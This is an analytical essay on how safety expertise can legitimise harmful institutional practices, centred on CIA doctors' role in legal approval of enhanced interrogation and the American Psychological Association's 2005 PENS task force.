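# How safety expertise can make harmful uses more acceptable to the institutions that run them

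## What it means for safety work to legitimise a harmful use

Institutions that interrogate prisoners, police crowds, fight wars or watch people often employ doctors, psychologists, ethicists or safety engineers to limit the harm they do. A doctor who monitors a coercive interrogation may protect the prisoner and may also help the interrogators win approval for it. *CIA medics monitored brutal interrogation tactics* (Braun, 2014) reports that in March 2003 a medical officer at a CIA prison in Poland objected when interrogators prepared Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, accused of planning the 9/11 attacks, for a third session of waterboarding (pouring water over the face of a man strapped to a board), and that the interrogators went ahead. Two years later, government lawyers told the CIA that its methods were legal. The Department of Justice's *Memo for CIA Re Interrogation Techniques for Al Qaeda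 Detainees* (2005) called medical monitoring and the checks around it "critically important to our conclusions".

A safeguard is any rule, person or technical feature meant to limit the harm of an activity, and safety expertise is the professional knowledge people use to limit that harm. To legitimise an activity is to make it appear lawful, proper or humane to those who must authorise it, carry it out or accept it. A safeguard can both limit an activity's harm and legitimise the activity, and it is difficult to tell which effect is larger in a given case.

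### Legitimacy and its audiences

Most research on legitimacy starts from the definition the sociologist Mark Suchman gave in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of some socially constructed system of norms and beliefs (quoted in full in Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016, *Organizational Legitimacy*). Suchman distinguished three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. An interrogator who fears prosecution, for example, may welcome a doctor in the room. Moral legitimacy rests on the audience's approval, as when a colleague sincerely thinks that medical care makes the procedure decent. Cognitive legitimacy comes from an activity being so familiar that people take it for granted. A recruit who has never seen an interrogation without a doctor may not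 think about it at all.

The definition concerns perception, so an activity can be legitimate in this sense and still be wrong. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) separates an action that people see as meeting their norms from one that does meet them. The claim that a doctor's presence legitimised an interrogation is therefore about what certain people came to believe. Legitimation is not always regrettable. Deephouse and colleagues mention that British Columbia decided to give access to its timber only to contractors who could demonstrate acceptable safety standards. Safety work helped those contractors gain permission to log, which is hard to object to.

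Inside an institution that uses force or surveillance, the audiences that matter most are the lawyers who must say whether an act is legal, the commanders who must authorise it and answer for it, the staff who must be willing to carry it out, and the overseers, such as inspectors general and legislative committees, who can stop it or leave it alone. These people do not each examine the activity independently. Deephouse and colleagues call an organisation "proper" when an audience has deliberately examined and approved it, and "accepted" when nobody questions it any more. They observe that acceptance often results from recent approval by another influential body. They write about organisations but think much of their analysis may also apply to practices. If it does, a doctor's assurance can influence the commander and the guard as well as the lawyer, because the lawyer relies on the doctor,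 the commander on the lawyer's opinion, and the guard on the commander's order.

*665* (Weizman, 2016) describes a meeting in 2002 at which Daniel Reisner, who headed the international law division of the Israeli military, asked a group of experts on law and military ethics how many civilian deaths they would accept in the killing of one armed militant. Each wrote down a number, and the average was 3.14. International law requires that civilian harm not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it gives no numerical threshold, and Reisner told Weizman, "As a lawyer I need numbers to work with." Weizman, an architect who studies modern warfare, argues that the fact that somebody did a calculation comes to justify the attack. The story shows how a number based only on the opinions of the people in the room could serve as a professional benchmark, though it does not establish that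 the figure affected any particular strike.

### The difference from ethics washing

Critics often accuse technology companies of ethics washing, which means using ethical language or structures for appearance, with little effect on conduct. Bietti (2020) writes of "shallow appearances of ethical behavior" in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. A much-cited example is the outside advisory council on AI that Google announced in March 2019. Its unpaid members were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's research teams were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days.

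Even genuine safety work can legitimise a harmful use. The doctor may be sincere and competent, and may stop sessions that would have crippled the prisoner. A lawyer can then cite that competence as a reason to approve the next session. An effective safeguard may even legitimise more than a hollow one, because an overseer who looks closely will find that it works. Legitimation and ethics washing also call for different remedies. Giving an ethics office real power over decisions is a good answer to ethics washing, but it could strengthen legitimation, since the office's approval would then be more convincing.

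An investigator who suspects ethics washing checks whether conduct changed once the safeguard was in place. To identify legitimation, the investigator looks at the earlier decision and checks whether the institution approved or extended an activity it would otherwise have dropped. Asking the experts about their motives can't settle either question. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, point out that ethicists whom firms and governments recruit into ethics washing may not be in a position to realise it. Bietti warns against dismissing all ethical work in technology because some of it is for show.

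### Four routes

Safety work can legitimise a harmful use in at least four ways. Lawyers can make a safeguard part of their argument that an act is legal, as they did with the CIA's doctors. A professional body can approve its members' participation, which may lead staff and overseers to see the work as ordinary professional practice. An institution may use a tool more often because each use does less harm, a concern critics have raised about Tasers. People may also take safety language to mean that somebody has checked the use, when nobody has established that anyone did. Whether this is happening with AI companies' contracts with the US military is an open question.

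Talk of "precision" in war is an older example of reassuring language. L'Homme and Perez (2026) argue that it has made war look morally respectable from the Gulf War to Gaza, and that AI in weapons systems sustains this illusion and may lower the threshold for using force.

### Harm per use and total harm

Harm per use is the average harm done each time someone uses a practice or tool. It is what a doctor or engineer can usually see and improve. Total harm also depends on how much use there is. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco policy, takes its formula from the drug-policy scholars Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, who multiply the harmfulness of each use by the intensity of use per user and by the prevalence of use. An institution usually needs permission before it can use anything, so the version that suits it has a term for that:

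**Total harm = A × N × h**

Here A is the chance that the institution authorises the practice, N is the number of uses if it does, and h is the harm per use. Because A is a probability, their product is an expected total, meaning the average over many similar situations. In a hypothetical example, safeguards cut the harm per use from 10 units to 4 but also make approval more likely and use more frequent.

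| | A | N | h | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 0.4 | 100 | 10 | 400 |
| With safeguards | 0.9 | 150 | 4 | 540 |

Harm per use has fallen by 60%, but total harm has risen by 35% because the expected number of uses, A × N, went from 40 to 135. For the safeguards to reduce total harm, 135 × h would have to be less than 400, so h would have to be below about 2.96. To achieve that, the experts would have had to remove a little over 70% of the harm of each use.

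This result required both changes. If approval had become likelier but the number of uses had stayed at 100, the total would have been 360, and if only the number of uses had grown, it would have been 240. The same safeguards substantially reduce total harm when they barely affect the decision to go ahead. If A rises only to 0.5 and N only to 110, total harm is 0.5 × 110 × 4 = 220, a fall of 45%. Total harm also falls if the institution was going to proceed whatever the experts did, so that A is 1 with or without them. In that case it drops from 1,000 to 600, even if the number of uses still grows from 100 to 150. A familiar defence of taking part, that the use would have happened anyway, relies on this last case.

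Whether the experts reduced total harm therefore depends heavily on how likely approval would have been without the safeguards. With the other figures as in the table, they reduced it if that probability was above 0.54 and increased it if it was below. Two people who agree about everything that happened in the interrogation room should still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the probability at 0.6 and the other at 0.5.

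The formula adds up harms to different people as if they were interchangeable, and it omits any benefit the activity may have. It also treats the three terms as independent, when the concern is that they change together.

Weizman (2006) raised that worry early, in *Thanatotactics*, writing about Israel's targeted killings of Palestinian militants from the air. The head of the Israeli air force, Eliezer Shakedy, had claimed that civilian deaths in these strikes had fallen from one for every combatant to twenty percent. Weizman allowed that better technology might reduce unintended deaths. But he replied that people tolerate a "lesser evil" more readily and armies apply it more easily, so a conflict may last longer and the smaller harms may add up to more than the large one they were meant to avoid. He presented this as a possibility, and he also reported the opposing view that precise methods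 restrain a government that would otherwise do something worse. Shakedy said that the only alternative to air strikes was a ground operation and the reoccupation of Gaza. Within weeks Israel attacked Gaza and then Lebanon on a much larger scale. These attacks support Shakedy's view that the harsher option was real, but they also show that having the milder option did not prevent it.

### How much use rises when harm falls

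Public health has better data than the study of war on whether safety measures encourage risky behaviour, and most of it is reassuring. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that people drove safer cars carelessly enough to more than cancel the benefit. The National Academies chapter reports that later research has refuted him. People in safer cars do speed more, but fewer people die overall. One 1993 study estimated that air bags reduced deaths by between 13.8 and 26.1%, though it also found that more pedestrians and cyclists died, so some of the harm moved to people outside the car. MacCoun's 1998 review of research on such responses found little evidence that they produce net increases in harm. Most studies found slight increases in the risky behaviour, which reduced the gains in safety without eliminating them.

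Cigarettes are the exception in the chapter. Light and filter cigarettes led more people to smoke, and to smoke more each day on average.

Needle exchanges relate more closely to legitimation, because a government that runs them appears to approve of injecting drugs. Opponents in the US Congress said the exchanges would "send the wrong signal". But an expert panel of the National Research Council found no credible evidence that drug use increased among participants, so apparent official approval of an activity does not always increase it.

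It is not clear how far any of this applies to interrogation or policing. Drivers and drug users bear much of the risk themselves and do not need anyone's approval before they start. The official who authorises an interrogation feels none of the pain, and may be held back mainly by the law and by what colleagues will accept. Legitimation loosens these restraints, so officials could respond to a safeguard more strongly than drivers do. They could also respond less strongly, if the institution had already decided what to do.

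### The alternative that nobody observes

Suppose the institution in the invented example adopts the safeguards. An investigator who gains access to the records can count 150 uses at 4 units of harm each, or 600 units in total. Without the safeguards, there would have been either no programme or one that did 1,000 units of harm. A critic who assumes the first can say the experts made 600 units of harm possible, while a defender who assumes the second can say they prevented 400. The investigator cannot tell who is right from the records of what happened to prisoners, because nobody observed what would have happened without the experts.

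Experts are badly placed to judge whether their own work legitimises a harmful use. A doctor remembers the session she stopped, but she can't observe whether a legal department would have rejected the whole programme without a doctor.

Road safety researchers can compare many states and years, yet the National Academies chapter still calls it a complex task to isolate how much seat belt laws contribute to the change in deaths. The problem is worse for a secret interrogation programme, which offers one case and no comparison group. The chapter also warns that a failed attempt at harm reduction can do lasting damage that is hard to reverse, and it suggests that governments hold such measures to a higher standard of proof and take one step at a time.

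Some evidence bears on what would have happened otherwise. Records of how often officers used force before and after a new weapon arrived can provide some information about N. Documents from before a decision can show whether the people who approved it relied on a safeguard, which bears on A. These documents are weaker evidence than they look, because a lawyer who relied on the doctors might have found another argument without them.

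## Medical monitoring as legal cover for CIA interrogation

The CIA's interrogation programme left an unusually full set of such documents. From 2002 the agency held suspected members of al-Qaeda in secret prisons abroad and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on some of them. These included slapping them, slamming them into a flexible wall, confining them in a box, keeping them awake for days, and waterboarding them. The Office of Medical Services (OMS), which supplies the agency's doctors, psychologists and physician assistants, screened the prisoners before interrogation and monitored them during it.

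The chief of the CIA's Office of Medical Services (OMS) wrote an internal history of this work in 2007. The agency released it, with deletions, as *Summary and Reflections of Chief of Medical Services on OMS Participation* (2018). The chief was defending the office against what the chief saw as a distorted public picture, so the history's favourable judgements need checking. But the chief also wrote frankly about mistakes and about what the lawyers needed from the doctors, saying that the 2005 legal memos had underscored as never before the "OMS role in legitimizing the program".

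### A definition that turns on intent

A US statute makes torture abroad a crime. It covers acts "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a prisoner. Mental pain counts as severe only if it amounts to "prolonged mental harm" and comes from one of four listed causes, such as a threat of imminent death.

On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law permits, interpreted the torture statute very narrowly. *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), a review by the CIA's own Inspector General, summarizes the main points of that interpretation. To count as torture, physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, and psychological harm had to last for months or years. An interrogator broke the law only if causing severe pain was his "precise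 objective".

Clinicians could help the CIA argue both that the pain was not severe and that nobody intended it to be. If they examined a prisoner and expected no severe pain, the agency could say that it expected none either. If they were present with the power to stop a session, the agency could cite this as evidence that nobody intended severe pain, since someone who did would be unlikely to employ a person to prevent it. That inference is weak, because an interrogator who wants a prisoner to suffer severely may also want a doctor there to keep him alive and able to talk.

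### The approval of August 2002

The CIA wanted the Justice Department's ruling so that it could interrogate Abu Zubaydah, whom it had held since March 2002 and believed to be withholding information about coming attacks. Two contract psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, proposed methods from the military's SERE courses (Survival, Evasion, Resistance, Escape), which used mock captivity to prepare American troops for capture. CIA technical staff then gathered evidence that the methods were safe. According to the CIA history, almost 27,000 students had gone through the Air Force course between 1992 and 2001, and instructors had withdrawn only 0.14% of them for psychological reasons. In a paper that went to the Justice Department with the request, the technical staff warned that they could not promise the same result for a man forced through the process.

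In a classified opinion, also dated 1 August, the lawyers applied their narrow definition to ten techniques and found all of them legal. According to the CIA Inspector General, two of their grounds were that CIA staff would not intend to cause severe pain and would not in fact cause it. The lawyers took the constant presence of medically trained people, who could stop the interrogation if medically necessary, as a sign that the agency did not intend to cause severe physical pain.

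No doctor from the CIA's Office of Medical Services (OMS) had assessed the techniques for the lawyers. The OMS chief told the Inspector General that OMS was "neither consulted nor involved" in the first analysis of risks and benefits, and OMS did not see the technical staff's papers until the spring of 2003. The lawyers were therefore relying on a promise that medical staff would attend interrogations, without an OMS opinion that the techniques were safe.

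OMS then strengthened the safeguard on its own initiative. The agency had planned to have a medic present throughout and a doctor when needed, but OMS thought a doctor and a physician assistant should both be present, at least for waterboarding. It asked two doctors whether they would take part, and both agreed. Approval reached the prison on 3 August. The next day, the interrogators moved from slapping to waterboarding within six hours.

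Medical staff took part voluntarily. The chief writes that most of them based their decision on the 2002 legal guidance, though experience of the programme later reinforced it. But the lawyers had judged the interrogations legal partly because medical staff would attend, so each group could sincerely believe that the other had dealt with the harder question.

### What the guidelines asked of clinicians

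OMS began writing rules for its staff in early 2003, and the agency's lawyers were wary of them. In March the head of the legal group at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the chief that formal guidelines would need approval from senior management, and suggested keeping them at the discussion stage for now. In April OMS sent its field staff a nine-page document with the word "draft" in the title.

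By December 2004 these had grown into the CIA's much longer *OMS Guidelines on Medical and Psychological Support to Detainee Rendition* (2004). Clinicians had to examine each prisoner on arrival, look for conditions that ruled out particular techniques, recheck him regularly and record what they found. They also had to treat illness and make sure he received enough food and water. The document set limits on cold, noise, hunger, standing and sleep deprivation, and required a physician to be present for waterboarding. It also restated medical officers' professional obligation to do no harm.

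But OMS adapted the care to suit the interrogation. It told staff that treatment should not "undermine the anxiety and dislocation" that the techniques were meant to produce. Check-ups should not appear "overly attentive", and a clinician could carry them out disguised as a guard. The chief argues in the history that most prisoners soon realised from the medical attention that nobody intended to harm them seriously. Care that staff were told to play down seems unlikely to have reassured them much.

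The guidelines barred any enhanced technique unless clinicians at the site examined the prisoner and confirmed that they did not expect it to cause "severe physical or mental pain or suffering", the wording of the criminal statute. A footnote defined mental harm by quoting the Justice Department's August 2002 opinion, under which the harm had to last months or years. A psychologist can judge whether a man is depressed or losing touch with reality, but the guidelines required clinicians to reach a legal conclusion based on a definition that lawyers had supplied.

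### How the lawyers used the doctors in 2005

In 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public, the CIA asked the Justice Department to review nearly all its interrogation techniques again. This time the lawyers talked to OMS at length and asked for the criticisms it had written for the Inspector General. In January 2005 the CIA faxed them the new guidelines. The lawyers' opinion approving the waterboard drew on the doctors' objections to how interrogators had used it.

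The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to Certain Techniques* (10 May 2005) assessed each technique separately. The lawyers said that their conclusions rested on what the agency had told them, including "the physical and psychological assessments made of the detainee". They quoted the requirement that clinicians confirm that they expect no severe pain. They added that medical staff watched for distress that amounted to the severe suffering prohibited by the statute, and could stop a technique that became unsafe. The reliance was now circular on paper as well as between colleagues, because the lawyers had defined severe suffering, the doctors certified that a prisoner would not experience it as defined, and the lawyers cited the certification.

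The lawyers copied some of the doctors' reasoning into their legal opinion almost word for word. To show that a restricted diet was safe, OMS had noted that commercial weight-loss programmes in the United States keep people on 1,000 calories a day for weeks without medical supervision. The lawyers repeated the comparison and called it "instructive" on medical safety, while admitting that a volunteer on a diet is in a different position from a prisoner.

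During the waterboarding of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in 2003, the doctor present worried that he would swallow enough water to dangerously lower the sodium in his blood, and had the interrogators alternate water with saline. Two years later, the lawyers listed saline among the CIA's precautions. The saline addressed a real danger, but it also removed a medical reason to stop and gave the lawyers another sign that the CIA was taking care.

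The lawyers acknowledged in the memo on single techniques that a full assessment had to consider the combined effects of several techniques. They considered these in a companion memo of the same date and concluded that the planned combinations would also be legal. Monitoring mattered more to this conclusion because one technique might leave a prisoner more vulnerable to the next, and the lawyers relied on the medical staff to notice. The department's remark that monitoring was "critically important" comes from this round of opinions.

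The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of United States Obligations Under Article 16* (30 May 2005) dealt with an international ban on cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, which covers more than torture. The lawyers argued that the ban did not apply to CIA prisons because the prisons were outside US territory. In case they were wrong, they also considered whether the programme would "shock the conscience", the American constitutional test. They concluded that it would not, partly because medical screening and monitoring lowered the risk of suffering. They conceded that coercive interrogation in other settings, for other purposes, or "absent the CIA's safeguards" might fail the test. This is the closest the lawyers came in the memos to saying that the safeguards could decide the matter, though these also included limits on who could authorise a technique and on whom interrogators could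 use it.

### What the interrogators did

The lawyers who approved waterboarding in 2002 relied on the CIA's assurance that repetition would "not be substantial", since the techniques lose their effect after a few uses. The CIA Inspector General watched the tapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation and counted 83 applications of water, most of them shorter than ten seconds. The interrogators also poured large volumes of water continuously, whereas the lawyers had approved a small, controlled amount on a damp cloth. One of the contract psychologists said the agency's version was different because it was "for real".

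The CIA's Office of Medical Services (OMS) had not known enough to object at the time. In the winter of 2002–03 it asked the Navy, the only service still using the waterboard in training, how the technique worked there. Most waterboarded trainees had a single application, and none had more than two. The OMS chief counted more than 180 applications for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in March 2003, which lasted on average twice as long as Abu Zubaydah's. The chief called both cases an "amateurish experiment" because nobody had good reason beforehand to expect the method to work or to be safe.

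When the agency reported all this to the Justice Department in July 2003, the department replied that the departures did not matter legally. The Inspector General records that the Attorney General knew interrogators had used the waterboard 119 times on one man and that he considered this well within the approval.

In 2014 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published findings from its study of the programme, parts of which the CIA disputed. The committee found that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the Justice Department, whose lawyers had made their approval depend on the agency's descriptions. It quoted a medical officer who described Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's waterboarding as a "series of near drownings". It also found that CIA staff had subjected at least five detainees to rectal rehydration or feeding without a documented medical need. The OMS guidelines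 allowed rectal rehydration, on grounds of staff safety, for prisoners who refused to drink. In at least some cases, then, a procedure that looked like medical care on paper may have been used to control detainees.

The committee's figures also differ from those the lawyers had. In May 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel understood that the CIA had held 94 detainees and used enhanced techniques on 28. For the programme as a whole, the committee counted at least 119 detainees, 39 of whom had undergone the techniques. There were too few cases after May 2005 to explain the difference.

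### Whether doctors restrained the interrogators

In 2005 Leonard Rubenstein, the president of Physicians for Human Rights, and three colleagues published an article in JAMA on coercive interrogation and medical ethics. By the OMS chief's summary, they argued that the presence of clinicians emboldened interrogators and so put prisoners in more danger. The chief answered that the opposite was true. According to the CIA history, clinicians "unquestionably moderated interrogations and led to more benign interrogation guidelines".

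Some documented events support the chief. In the early months, an OMS psychologist barred the aggressive interrogation of a new arrival who seemed too vulnerable. A physician assistant intervened when interrogators belted another prisoner's arms behind his back and hoisted him by them. The prisoner was Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The Office of Legal Counsel recorded that medical assessments had ruled out some or all of the techniques for certain detainees.

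Some of the worst abuses happened when no clinician was watching. A debriefer with no training as an interrogator racked an unloaded pistol beside al-Nashiri's head and revved a power drill while al-Nashiri stood naked and hooded. The interrogation team and the physician assistant were absent. In November 2002 the agency held a prisoner, Gul Rahman, at a site where interrogators used sleep deprivation, nakedness and cold showers. The agency did not class these as enhanced techniques, so it required no medical monitoring and did not tell the Office of Medical Services (OMS) about the interrogations. A visiting physician assistant had recommended warmer clothing for the prisoners as the weather grew colder. Staff later left Rahman on a short chain on a concrete floor, naked below the waist, on a night when the temperature fell to 31°F, and by morning he had died of hypothermia.

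Rahman's death is good evidence that monitoring could have prevented harm, but weaker evidence about how doctors affect interrogators' behavior, because the site also had an inexperienced manager and no written rules on interrogation. In January 2003 the CIA responded with guidelines that required medical checks for detainees and medical monitoring of every enhanced technique. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on those guidelines two years later.

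The waterboarding of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed is the hardest case for the chief. A doctor was present and examined him repeatedly, yet interrogators applied the waterboard more than 80 times within 24 hours. When OMS headquarters heard of it, a senior OMS official told the Counterterrorist Center that this was excessive and pointless, and the centre sent a cable suggesting less reliance on the waterboard. The protest reduced the pace, and interrogators resumed two days later at a much lower level, but they used the waterboard about 90 more times over the following week, about half of the total. The medical officer's objection that Braun reported dates from the same month.

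The doctor's role helps explain why he did not stop the treatment. OMS was responsible for safety, and he was struck by how well Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was withstanding it. A medical veto based on the risk of injury does not prevent suffering that the prisoner can survive.

The CIA limited sleep deprivation but still allowed it to go on for days. In October 2003, a prisoner who had been awake for about 21 hours began to hallucinate that dogs were attacking his family. The agency then lowered its usual limit from 72 hours to 48, and the limit for the enhanced form from 264 hours to 180. The reductions were real, but 180 hours is still seven and a half days. The Senate committee found that at least five detainees hallucinated during prolonged sleep deprivation and that the CIA continued it in at least two of those cases.

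Interrogators kept prisoners awake by chaining them upright, and after several days their legs swelled. Medical staff had the chains loosened or, in the worst cases, had the prisoner seated with his legs raised, but the interrogators still kept him awake. On three occasions they chained a man lying down, in a position too uncomfortable for sleep, so that his legs could recover "without impairing interrogation requirements", in the words of the Office of Legal Counsel. Without the treatment, the interrogators would have had to let prisoners rest or let the swelling become dangerous.

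The chief's claim about milder guidelines is correct, but some of the improvement had little practical effect. In August 2004 the Justice Department was willing to allow waterboarding on up to 15 days in a month, with up to 20 minutes of poured water a day. OMS thought this medically risky and, with the programme's managers, cut the limits to five days and 12 minutes. But the agency had last used the waterboard in March 2003, so no detainee benefited from the tighter limits. They did appear in the 2005 opinions, where they made the technique look more controlled than it had been in practice.

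The released records show that medical staff made some sessions less dangerous and allowed some to last longer. The chief came close to saying so, writing that the limits medical staff set let interrogators obtain as much information as possible without putting the prisoner at medical risk. The records do not show that interrogators grew bolder because a doctor was in the room. They do not reveal what the interrogators were thinking, and the agency never compared similar interrogations with and without clinicians.

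### Whether the opinions were medical

*Ethics Abandoned*, a 2013 report on the doctors' role by a task force of medical, legal, military and ethics experts, found that the medical opinions supporting the techniques lacked a clinical basis. The guidelines support this finding for waterboarding. In them, OMS warned its staff that its advice on the technique came from very limited knowledge of very few people, whose responses had varied, and asked them to record every application in detail to better inform future medical judgements.

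The CIA Inspector General recommended a review of whether each interrogation technique worked. The agency's Office of Medical Services (OMS), which had by then been advising on safety for more than a year, replied that it lacked the data. It also wanted written assurance that such a study would not break the law against experimenting on prisoners.

Some of the guidelines had a scientific basis, so the criticism does not apply to all of them. The limits on exposure to cold water drew on studies of how quickly people develop hypothermia, and those on noise drew on standards for protecting hearing. But the opinion that mattered most to the lawyers was that a frightened prisoner would not suffer severely when kept awake for days and repeatedly struck and doused during that time, and no clinical test measures whether such suffering is severe. The main evidence was the experience of SERE trainees,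 who, unlike the prisoners, knew that the course would end and that their instructors would not seriously harm them. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged this difference but still approved the techniques.

An existing rule of medical ethics would have kept doctors out of the interrogations. In 1975, after British forces had used coercive interrogation in Northern Ireland, the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Tokyo, which told doctors not to take part in or be present during torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading procedures. American lawyers asked only whether the techniques amounted to torture, so a doctor could stay within the law as they described it and still breach the Declaration. The World Medical Association later added that doctors should not use medical knowledge to assist any interrogation, "legal or illegal". The American Psychological Association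 was more permissive towards its own members.

The chief thought the ethicists gave too much weight to the patient and too little to society's interest in preventing attacks. On this view, OMS staff were obliged to support legal, safe and effective measures. The argument depends on the measures being legal, and the staff had relied on the lawyers for that judgment.

### Whether the CIA could have done without them

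The 2005 approvals relied on doctors. The lawyers made their conclusions conditional on the agency's medical safeguards, so an interrogator who dispensed with the clinicians would have lost the protection of those opinions. Without the doctors, though, the lawyers might well have found another way to approve the programme. They had other arguments, including the safety record of SERE training and the claim that the ban on cruel treatment did not apply outside the United States. Their earlier decisions also show how willing they were to approve. In August 2002 they suggested that necessity or self-defence might excuse an interrogator who committed torture, and in 2003 they accepted more than a hundred applications of a technique that they had approved on the understanding that repetition would be limited.

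The agency also used harsh methods without doctors when nobody required doctors to be present, as it did at the site where Rahman died, so a lack of medical staff did not prevent the use of those methods. But the agency's own lawyers had thought waterboarding risky enough to need a ruling from the Justice Department, and some military officials objected to similar methods at the time, so its approval was not certain throughout the government.

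A refusal by every doctor in the CIA's Office of Medical Services (OMS) would probably have mattered more in 2005 than in 2002. In 2002 the lawyers needed only an assurance that somebody with medical training would attend, and the agency could have looked for a doctor elsewhere, as it had done for the psychologists who designed the programme. By 2005 the legal opinions drew on years of OMS records and on the details of its guidelines, which a newly hired doctor could not have replaced quickly.

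In May 2005 the CIA took custody of Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom it believed to be one of al-Qaeda's most senior leaders, and some officials wanted to waterboard him. The agency's Office of Medical Services (OMS) said it would take part only if there was real evidence that he had urgent information. A rumour spread that the doctors were withdrawing from the programme, and senior managers asked the OMS chief to explain. They also asked whether OMS would accept assurances from others in the agency that the waterboard was warranted. The chief said no, because OMS wanted to see the evidence directly. Senior managers then decided that the waterboard was unnecessary, so nobody found out whether the CIA would have gone ahead without its doctors.

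## How the American Psychological Association approved interrogation work

Clinicians who help with interrogations answer to their profession as well as their employer. A professional association writes an ethics code and can discipline members who break it. If the association approves of the work, members can do it without fearing for their professional standing, and their employer can tell critics that an outside body considers it ethical. In July 2005 the American Psychological Association, which has more than 120,000 members, announced that psychologists could ethically assist in national security interrogations. The main American associations of psychiatrists and physicians concluded the opposite.

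The fullest account of the psychologists' decision comes from an investigation that their association commissioned. In October 2014 the reporter James Risen published a book that accused the association of shaping its ethics policy to suit the government. The next month the association's board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor at the law firm Sidley Austin, to investigate. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) draws on more than 50,000 documents, including many of the association's old emails, and on interviews with 148 people. The lawyers could not compel anyone to testify and had no security clearance, and a few important witnesses refused to meet them. Their account is therefore much stronger on what the association's officials did than on what military leaders wanted.

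They also describe a dispute inside the CIA that shows why an ethical opinion could be useful even in a secret programme. In late 2002 the head of the agency's Office of Medical Services complained that James Mitchell, one of the contract psychologists behind the CIA's methods, was taking part in interrogations. The agency asked Melvin Gravitz, a psychologist and longtime CIA contractor, whether this was ethical. In February 2003 Gravitz advised that psychologists had an obligation to the nation as well as to individuals, and that the association's ethics code allowed some flexibility. This satisfied the head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, and Mitchell carried on. The investigators found no sign that anyone at the association knew of the opinion. A stricter opinion might not have stopped Mitchell, but the agency had thought the question serious enough to ask for advice.

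### The consultation teams at Guantánamo

At Guantánamo Bay and similar sites, the US military assigned psychologists to behavioral science consultation teams, which supported interrogations and the running of the prisons. The Defense Secretary had authorised harsh techniques much like the CIA's, though not waterboarding. In December 2002 Air Force staff from the SERE courses came to Guantánamo to show interrogators how to use the courses' methods on prisoners. Their written procedure included a "watch officer", a standard position in SERE training.

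On 30 November 2004 the *New York Times* reported on a leaked document in which the Red Cross alleged that psychologists at Guantánamo had been involved in coercion "tantamount to torture". Other press reports alleged that clinicians had read prisoners' medical records and told interrogators about their phobias.

Military psychologists worried that their profession would now declare the work unethical. Two of them had a particular interest in the outcome because they were already drafting the military's own policy on psychologists in interrogation. They were Morgan Banks, the command psychologist of the Army's Special Operations Command, and Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Banks wanted the association's "good housekeeping" seal of approval, with no limits beyond those the military set for itself.

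### Who sat on the task force

In February 2005 the association's board set up the Presidential Task Force on Ethics and National Security, known as PENS. Staff had suggested ten members, four of them from the military or the Defense Department. The board put that list aside and invited nominations. It received 111 names, about 70% of them from outside the military and government.

Dunivin's letter to the selection committee then named five of the six Defense Department members it later chose. The five she wanted included Banks and Larry James, an Army colonel who had led the psychologists at Guantánamo before Dunivin. The task force had four other members, one of whom chaired it without a vote, so Defense Department psychologists and contractors outnumbered the other voters six to three.

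Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, ran the association's most influential department and attended the meeting as an observer. He told the investigators that he had spoken there to influence the outcome. Several senior officials knew of the marriage, but none disclosed the conflict of interest.

The association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, drafted the task force's report and wrote nearly all the emails that the chair sent to the members under her own name. The task force's membership was weighted towards the military, but the association's leaders cited the signatures of the three outsiders as proof that a diverse group had agreed. That membership might have been defensible if the association had presented the report as the military's view.

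### Safe, legal, ethical and effective

The task force met from 24 to 26 June 2005. Its report said that psychologists could advise on interrogations if they took no part in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and if they tried to ensure that the methods were "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". That phrase came from the military policy that Banks and Dunivin were drafting. Banks presented it as a safeguard for prisoners, but it left much to judgement. Ten years later he told the investigators that hanging a prisoner upside down from the ceiling would not be safe, but making him hold a push-up position might be acceptable.

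Michael Wessells, an expert on protecting children in war zones and one of the three outsiders, tried twice to tighten the rules. He first proposed that the association define forbidden treatment by the Geneva Conventions, regardless of the government's position on them. The military members replied that they could not publicly contradict US law, and the association's president-elect, Gerald Koocher, called international law a distraction. The Justice Department's narrow definition of torture was public by then, so a ban on torture that followed US law might permit much of what had caused the scandal.

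Wessells then asked for rules on specific techniques, such as sleep deprivation and stress positions. Behnke's draft contained one restriction, which told psychologists not to advise on techniques that caused psychological distress, except for a clear and legitimate purpose such as preventing violence. Several of the military members objected even to this. Banks handwrote a replacement that said only that psychologists should be "mindful" that a prisoner might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

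Behnke promised the outsiders that a casebook of concrete examples would follow within four to six months, and they accepted the report as a first step. Wessells resigned from the task force six months later, when he learned that nobody had started the casebook. In 2011 Behnke produced a 30-page document of examples and told colleagues he would post it "quietly, very quietly" on the association's website.

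The report did set some limits. The task force decided that the ethics code covered national security work, although a CIA psychologist had argued in 2004 that it should not. It also barred psychologists from both treating a prisoner and advising on his interrogation. This ruled out one kind of dual role, in which a professional owes duties to a person and to the institution acting on that person. But the military members did not oppose either point, and Behnke described both as easy ones to make.

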